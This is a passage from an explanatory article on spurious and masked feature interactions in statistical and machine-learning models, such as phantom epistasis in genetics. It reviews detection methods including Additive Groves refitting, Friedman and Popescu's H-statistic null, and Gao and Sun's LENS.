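With few markers, the kernel interaction model predicted additive traits better than the additive model did. This advantage disappeared once the markers were dense enough to represent the causal variants individually. The real *Arabidopsis* trait followed the same pattern, which suggests that most of the initial advantage came from missing variants. In rice, the kernel model kept a small advantage even with a million markers, while a second model with only pairwise interactions predicted less accurately than the additive model from 10,000 markers onwards. The kernel model's remaining advantage could reflect real interactions or causes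 that even a million markers do not capture, and the experiment does not distinguish between the two.

A breeder who only wants good predictions can use such a model without worrying about its interpretation. *Emerging issues in genomic selection* likewise says that phantom epistasis makes it harder to learn about causes, but that a model that misrepresents the genetics can still improve prediction.

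### Why the usual checks fail

Held-out accuracy cannot show that this kind of interaction is false, because the interaction does improve predictions. In the thermometer example, the best additive model, with curves of any shape, explains 40% of the variance in risk in new patients, and adding the product raises this to 44%. In the example with markers $A$ and $B$, the share rises from 29% to 43%. Comparing a model with one refitted without the interaction would therefore favour keeping the false interaction in both cases.

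Flexible main effects do not remove these interactions either. Splines remove a false interaction that comes from an omitted curve, but the thermometer equation already contains the right curves and still requires the product term. The genetic example has no curves to fit because each marker takes only two values.

Replication in a new sample from the same population also fails to expose the false interaction, since the proxies are related to the cause in the same way there. Ignatieva and Ferreira simulated 100 cases with a hidden additive variant and 10,000 people. The significant false interactions replicated in 10,000 other people from the same simulated population. Collecting more observations with rare combinations of the two features helps to separate a product from a pair of curves, but here it only makes the estimate of the misleading regression function more precise.

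A replication in a different population is more informative. If the true temperatures had a variance of 4 instead of 1, with the same thermometers, the product coefficient would be 0.40 instead of 0.22, even though temperature affects risk in the same way. A change like this is a sign that the interaction may come from proxies, but it isn't proof, because a real interaction can also change if its strength depends on something else that differs between the populations.

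### Measuring the cause

If the analyst measures the hidden variant in the genetic example and adds it to the regression, the product coefficient becomes zero, because half of the chromosomes with both markers lack the variant and have an outcome of 0. If every chromosome with both markers had the variant, even a perfect measurement would not let the regression distinguish the variant's effect from an interaction between the markers.

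An imperfect measurement removes only part of the interaction. Suppose the clinic buys a third thermometer with an error variance of 0.1 and adds its reading, with all the squares and products, to the regression. The coefficient on the product of the first two readings falls from 0.22 to 0.01. Researchers often infer unmeasured variants from nearby markers. Hemani and colleagues found in simulations that realistic errors in this step left the test statistics inflated, but they still recommend routinely including the best available estimate of the additive effect.

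Ignatieva and Ferreira say that whole-genome sequencing largely solves the problem in humans. It can still miss large rearrangements of DNA and variants in repetitive regions. For studies without full sequences, they propose calculating how strong a hidden variant must be to produce the observed interaction. Their method reconstructs the ancestry of a reference sample and looks for groups of related chromosomes that match a combination of the two markers. An interaction is more credible if only an implausibly strong variant could explain it. They applied the method to 12 of the neighbouring pairs from the 2014 report. In each case, a hidden variant with an effect of less than 0.2 standard deviations could have produced the interaction, so they could not rule out phantom epistasis.

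Imperfect proxies can hide real interactions as well as create false ones, so poor measurement does not reliably make a study conservative about interactions. Suppose the outcome is the product of two independent traits, and a study measures each trait with noise whose variance equals the trait's. The average of each trait for a given reading is then half the reading, so the coefficient on the product of the readings shrinks from one to one quarter, while a main effect would shrink only to one half.

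### Controlling the features

An experiment can break the link between the features and the hidden cause. Warming one thermometer by hand raises its reading but does not change the patient's risk. In the genetic example, suppose a laboratory could add or remove marker $A$ at random without changing anything else on the chromosome. A quarter of the chromosomes with $B$ would then have the variant, whether or not they carried $A$, and none of those without $B$ would. The average outcome would therefore depend on $B$ alone, with no interaction.

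Randomising one of the features is enough here because it makes that feature independent of the variant and the other feature taken together, so the third condition no longer holds. If an interaction remains after the laboratory randomises only $A$, the experiment shows that the effect of $A$ differs between chromosomes with and without $B$, but not that $B$ is responsible, because $B$ may be a proxy for another variant that changes the effect of $A$. To test whether $B$ is responsible, the laboratory would have to randomise $B$ as well.

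## Testing an interaction by refitting the model without it

Sorokina and colleagues test whether accurate prediction requires an interaction between two features, whereas most of the methods described so far report the interactions in a single fitted model. They train one model without restrictions and another that cannot combine the two features, then compare the models' accuracy on held-out data. If the restricted model is clearly less accurate, they conclude that the features interact. If it is equally accurate, there is no evidence of an interaction.

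### How the comparison works

Let $F$ be the full model and $R_{xz}$ a model trained on the same data without any interaction between $x$ and $z$. The score is the increase in prediction error, scaled by the standard deviation of the outcome:

$$I_{xz}=\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}(R_{xz})-\mathrm{RMSE}(F)}{\mathrm{SD}(y)}.$$

RMSE is the root mean squared error on test data. Training involves random choices, so the error changes slightly even if the restriction does no harm. Sorokina and colleagues therefore train the full model ten times with different random seeds. They report an interaction if the score exceeds three standard deviations of the scaled error across these runs. All ten runs use the same data, so the threshold accounts for randomness in training but not for variation between samples. They note that one can also estimate the variation between samples, for example by cross-validation.

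The score depends only on predictions for real held-out cases, so a model's behaviour in regions without data cannot affect it. Removing the interaction therefore does not worsen the score in the potato example or in the experiment with the removed quadrant, where an additive function fits every data point.

The restricted model must still fit the main effects well, or it will predict worse even when the features do not interact. Suppose $x$ and $z$ are independent, each is 0 or 1 equally often, and the outcome is $x+z$. A decision tree combines two features when it splits on both along the same path. A restricted tree that splits on $x$ therefore cannot use $z$, and it explains only half of the variance. The comparison would then show a strong interaction even though the outcome is additive. Averaging many such trees hardly helps if one feature matters more, because most of the trees will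 split on that feature first.

Sorokina and colleagues solve this with Additive Groves, a model that averages many groves, each the sum of several trees. Within a grove, the algorithm trains each tree on what the other trees leave unexplained and retrains them in turn until the predictions stop changing. In the example, one tree can fit the effect of $x$ and another the effect of $z$. To prevent an interaction between $x$ and $z$, the algorithm trains two candidates for every tree, one without $x$ and one without $z$, and keeps the one that predicts better on cases outside its training sample. The trees start small and grow gradually, which helps the grove find additive structure. The final model averages 100 groves, each trained on a different random resample of the data.

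### Results on simulated and real data

Sorokina and colleagues tested the method on a known function of ten variables, one of which has no effect. The function adds $\log(x_3+x_5)$ to $\sqrt{2x_3}\;\pi^{x_1x_2}$ and then subtracts three terms: $x_2x_7$, $\arcsin x_4$, and the ratio $x_9/x_{10}$ multiplied by the square root of $x_7/x_8$.

The experiment used 1,000 points each for training, validation and testing. A preliminary selection step removed $x_6$, which is not in the formula, and $x_8$, which has almost no influence. Eight of the 28 pairs of remaining features interact.

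| Result | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Far above the threshold | $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_3$, $x_2x_3$, $x_2x_7$, $x_7x_9$ |
| Barely above the threshold | $x_9x_{10}$ |
| Missed | $x_3x_5$, $x_7x_{10}$ |

All 20 pairs without an interaction fell below the threshold. The weak and missed pairs involve $x_5$ or $x_{10}$, which vary only between 0.6 and 1 and so can do little to change another feature's effect. A separate test correctly found that $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ also interact as a group of three. Sorokina and colleagues mention no dependence among the ten variables, so these results provide little evidence of how well the method works on correlated inputs.

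On California house prices, the method found a strong interaction between latitude and longitude. This is expected, because the effect of a location is not simply a north–south effect plus an east–west effect. The method also found an interaction between a district's population and its total number of rooms. These two totals are probably strongly correlated, but a model with a separate curve for each and no interaction between them could not match the full model's accuracy, possibly because prices depend on the number of rooms per person.

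Sorokina, Caruana and colleagues (2009), in *Detecting and Interpreting Variable Interactions in Observational Ornithology Data*, applied the method to much noisier data. They had 20,000 observations and about 700 features for each bird species, and their models typically predicted only 2% to 5% better than a constant. Taking logarithms of bird counts, as ecologists usually do, can introduce interactions that the counts do not have, so they kept the counts and divided each prediction error by the observed count plus one.

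For the Western Meadowlark, a partial dependence plot of the full model showed a strong interaction between roads and cultivated land. The restricted model predicted just as well, with a score of −0.00009, below the threshold of 0.0005, and Sorokina and colleagues concluded that the data contain no such interaction. The result shows that the model did not need the apparent interaction for prediction, but a real interaction can also have a score near zero if the features are strongly dependent.

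Comparing separately trained models also introduces noise. *AICO* (2025), a paper on significance tests for single features, discusses this problem in LOCO, a method that retrains a model without the feature under test. Small differences between the two fits may not cancel and can end up in the test statistic. iLOCO-Split extends LOCO to pairs by refitting without each feature and without both. Gao and Sun tested iLOCO-Split on simulated data with three real interactions among 1,225 pairs. It returned 399 pairs on average, 98% of them false. Most of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features. Their result should have been zero, but the refits differed slightly. Gao and Sun did not test Additive Groves, whose threshold allows for some of this noise.

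### When correlation hides a real interaction

If two features are strongly correlated, a restricted model can replace most of their interaction with separate curves. Suppose the outcome is $xz$ plus noise, with half of its variance coming from the noise, and that both models fit as well as they possibly can. For normal features with correlation $r$, the score is then

$$I_{xz}=\frac{\sqrt{1+s}-1}{\sqrt2},\qquad s=\left(\frac{1-r^2}{1+r^2}\right)^2,$$

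where $s$ is the share of the product that no sum of curves can reproduce.

| Correlation | Score of the real interaction |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 0.12 |
| 0.9 | 0.004 |
| 0.99 | 0.00004 |

A third feature can hide an interaction even between two independent features. Suppose that $x$ interacts with $w$, and that $z$ is a near-copy of $x$. When Sorokina and colleagues prevent the trees from combining $x$ with $w$, the trees can combine $z$ with $w$ instead, and accuracy hardly falls. When they test $z$ and $w$, the trees can combine $x$ with $w$. Neither pair appears to interact, however strong the real interaction is. Methods based on partial dependence have a related problem, because the full model may use $x$ in some places and $z$ in others, so that the interaction appears as several weak ones.

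An imperfect copy of a feature distorts the test less than an exact copy does. Suppose the outcome is $xw$ plus noise with the same variance as $xw$. All features are normal with variance 1, $w$ is independent of the others, and $z$ is an imperfect copy of $x$, with correlation $r$ between them. A model that cannot combine $x$ with $w$ can use $r\,zw$ instead, which leaves a share of $1-r^2$ of the product's variance unexplained. The score for $x$ and $w$ falls from 0.29 without the copy to 0.06 at a correlation of 0.9 and 0.007 at 0.99. A model that cannot combine $z$ with $w$ predicts as well as the full model, because it can still use $xw$. With enough data, the test can therefore distinguish the real interaction from the spurious one unless the copy is exact.

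### Removing near-copies first

To prevent masking, Sorokina and colleagues remove redundant features before they test any pairs. They remove each feature in turn and restore it only if the error rises by more than three standard deviations. Every remaining feature then matters for accuracy. A feature's effect on accuracy also limits the interactions the method can find, because removing a feature is a stronger restriction than forbidding one of its interactions.

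In the bird study, a faster method first reduced the features to 50 for each species. Backward elimination then left eight for the Horned Lark and only one or two for some other species. Removing a feature sometimes improved predictions in these noisy data, so Sorokina and colleagues changed the procedure to recalculate its baseline whenever this happened.

The result depends on the order in which the analyst tries the features. If $x$ and $z$ are identical, the procedure removes whichever the analyst tries first. If it removes $x$, the analyst will report an interaction between $z$ and $w$, although the real one is between $x$ and $w$. Sorokina and colleagues suggest protecting features of interest from removal, but protecting both copies would bring back the masking.

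The order in which the procedure tries removing features can even determine whether there is an interaction. Suppose a dataset contains two exam scores, $x$ and $z$, and their average $t$, and the outcome is $t^2$. If the procedure tries $t$ first, it removes $t$, because the two scores determine the average. The outcome in terms of the remaining features is then $\left(\frac{x+z}{2}\right)^2$, which contains an interaction, as in the neural network example. If the procedure tries $x$ and $z$ first, it removes both and leaves only $t$, so there is no interaction. Removing the average creates the same problem as in phantom epistasis, where the cause is missing from the data. The analyst therefore needs to check a reported pair against the features that the procedure removed.

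### A reference distribution without interactions

Friedman and Popescu use refitting differently. They keep the full model and its H-statistic, and estimate how large the statistic would be if the features did not interact. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Fit an additive model $F_A$ to the data. With trees, this means allowing only one split per tree.
2. Calculate the residuals of $F_A$, shuffle them among the cases and add them to the additive predictions. With a random permutation $p$, the artificial outcomes are
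$$\tilde y_i=F_A(x_i)+\left(y_{p(i)}-F_A(x_{p(i)})\right).$$
3. Train the full model on these outcomes with the same settings as before.
4. Calculate the H-statistics of the new model.
5. Repeat with new permutations, and compare the original H-statistics with the resulting distribution.

The artificial outcomes come from an additive function, but the features keep their real values and all their dependence, which is a major advantage. In the earlier ridge-regression example, with a correlation of 0.99 and a penalty of 0.01, the fit to $x^2$ had a false product coefficient of 0.33. If the additive model is accurate, the artificial outcomes also follow $x^2$, so every refit has about the same false coefficient. The original H-statistic is then similar to those from the refits, so the analyst does not report an interaction.

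But the procedure cannot recover a real interaction that is almost indistinguishable in the data from a sum of two curves, one in each input. If the outcome is $xz$ and the correlation is 0.99, the additive model reproduces 99.99% of the product's variance, and the artificial data look almost the same as the real data. The procedure also doesn't protect against an unmeasured cause. When such a cause makes the product part of the regression function, the additive model leaves the product in the residuals and shuffling them destroys it. The original statistic can then stand out from the reference distribution even though the process has no interaction.

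Friedman and Popescu illustrate the method with ten refits per dataset. In their artificial data, it correctly identified a three-way interaction and a separate pair, and gave no evidence of other interactions. In data on 506 Boston neighbourhoods, it indicated interactions in four pairs of features. One pair was the share of lower-status residents and the distance to employment centres, and predicted house values rose sharply where both were very low. The most important rule combining these two features describes only five neighbourhoods, all in Back Bay or Beacon Hill, so the interaction may depend on a few unusual places.

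In a counter-test, Sorokina and colleagues generated five noise-free datasets with the additive outcome $x_1^2+x_2^2$ and ran 50 refits for each. In three of the five, the H-statistic from RuleFit was more than three standard deviations from the mean of its reference distribution, a false sign of an interaction. Their own method correctly found no interaction in any of the datasets. The absence of noise may have contributed to the failures, because the residuals then consist entirely of the additive model's errors. These errors follow a pattern, and shuffling turns that pattern into random noise that the original data did not have.

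Gao and Sun ran a larger test with 100 refits per dataset. When they ranked each pair's statistic among the values from the refits, no pair was significant after correction for multiple testing in any of 440 runs. A rank among 100 refits cannot give a p-value below 1/101, which is too high to remain significant after the correction when there are many pairs. Finding three interactions among 1,225 pairs would take about 63,000 refits, or five days on their graphics processor.

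They also tried approximating the reference distribution with a normal curve, which allows smaller p-values. On additive data with 50 features, the test then returned false pairs in every run, averaging 25 when the features were independent and 24 when some were strongly correlated, so correlation was not the main problem. In a similar simulation that contained real interactions, 83% of the false pairs joined two irrelevant features, whose H-statistics vary widely between fits. The same refits could provide a reference distribution for the undivided measure of interaction strength that Gao and Sun propose.

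### Replication on independent data

LENS, Gao and Sun's own method, needs only two fits. It splits the data into three equal parts and trains one model on each of the first two. For every pair of features, it calculates the first model's joint partial dependence on a grid and subtracts the row and column averages, which leaves a table $r_1$ of the interaction. It calculates a table $r_2$ for the second model in the same way, taking the values of the other features from the third part of the data. The share of the first pattern that the second model reproduces is

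$$\theta=\frac{\sum r_1r_2}{\sum r_1^2},$$

where the sums run over the cells of the grid, weighted by how common each value is.

The share can be high even when the pattern common to both models is negligible. LENS therefore multiplies $\theta$ by the strength of the first pattern and tests whether the result exceeds three limits: a quarter of that pattern's strength, a quarter of the typical strength of all pairs, and 2% of the standard deviation of the predictions. It then corrects for the number of pairs.

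In one split of a French motor insurance dataset, the strongest interaction was between a car's age and its brand, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between age and region ranked fifth, so a ranking by strength alone would have kept it, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it. Each model had estimated regional differences for new cars using a few hundred to a few thousand cars per region, and the estimates disagreed.

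LENS also did well in simulations with 20,000 rows and independent features. When three of 1,225 pairs had real interactions, LENS with XGBoost returned exactly those three in 19 of 20 runs. With neural networks, it returned exactly the three real pairs in all 60 runs, some of which had fewer pairs to test. On additive data, LENS with neural networks returned no false pairs in 60 runs with independent features, but it returned one false pair in 9 of 60 runs when some features had a correlation of 0.9.

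Splitting the data does not generally expose an artifact of collinearity, because every part of the data has the same correlations. Gao and Sun prove that comparing two independent fits cancels their random errors on average, but not the errors they share. In the ridge-regression example, both models would have a product coefficient of about 0.33, so the share $\theta$ would be close to 1. The false interaction would be about ten times as strong as the 2% limit. The shared error can also differ in size between the fits. In the earlier example of a network unit with two identical inputs, different starting weights led to product coefficients of 0.48 and 0.32. If these came from the two models, the second would reproduce two thirds of the first pattern. A split can expose an artifact only if the artifact's direction varies at random between fits.

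Gao and Sun's experiments show how much the lower limit on strength matters. Without the 2% limit, LENS with networks kept an average of 403 pairs on additive data with 50 independent features, and 378 when some features were correlated. These patterns were extremely weak, but both networks had learned them. With a 1% limit, LENS with networks kept false pairs in 25% of runs with independent features and 70% of runs with correlated ones. For XGBoost, the rates were 25% and 50%. Correlation therefore made noticeable false interactions more common.

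Raising the limit further is not a good solution. In the experiment with noisy copies of two interacting features, a limit of 10% removed nearly all the proxy pairs that XGBoost had learned, but on a separate set of benchmark functions it also removed 84% of the real interactions that were above 2%. Gao and Sun suggest, but have not tested, training the second model with a different algorithm. This would probably remove the proxy pairs in their experiment, since networks seldom learned them, but it would also remove real interactions that only one algorithm can represent. A restricted refit could also help, because a model that cannot use a proxy pair can still use the original features.

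Stability across refits is also limited evidence, because a false division caused by correlation can recur in every refit. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* refits its models on five subsets of each dataset. For 71% of 376 features, all five refits divided the data in the same way. Any two subsets share three quarters of their rows, so some agreement is unsurprising. When features are strongly correlated, the paper recommends using a different effect measure, RHALE, to divide the data into regions.

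### Which safeguards address which mechanisms

The table shows how well the main safeguards address the five ways dependence can affect interactions. "Yes" means a safeguard removes the false interaction if the analyst applies it well and has enough data. "Partly" means it reduces the problem or works only in some cases, and a dash means it does not help. Replication in the same population has only dashes because it guards against random fitting error, which can occur without dependence.

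| Safeguard | Omitted curve | Unneeded interaction in a flexible model | Unrealistic inputs | Definition tied to the input distribution | Unmeasured cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squares or smooth curves as controls | Yes | – | – | – | – |
| Incentive for repeated splits | – | Partly | Partly | – | – |
| Accumulated local effects | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | – |
| Hierarchical orthogonality | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | – |
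| Refit without the interaction | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | – |
| Reference distribution without interactions | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Replication in the same population | – | – | – | – | – |
| More cases with rare combinations | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | – |
| Measuring the hidden cause | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Randomising a feature | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
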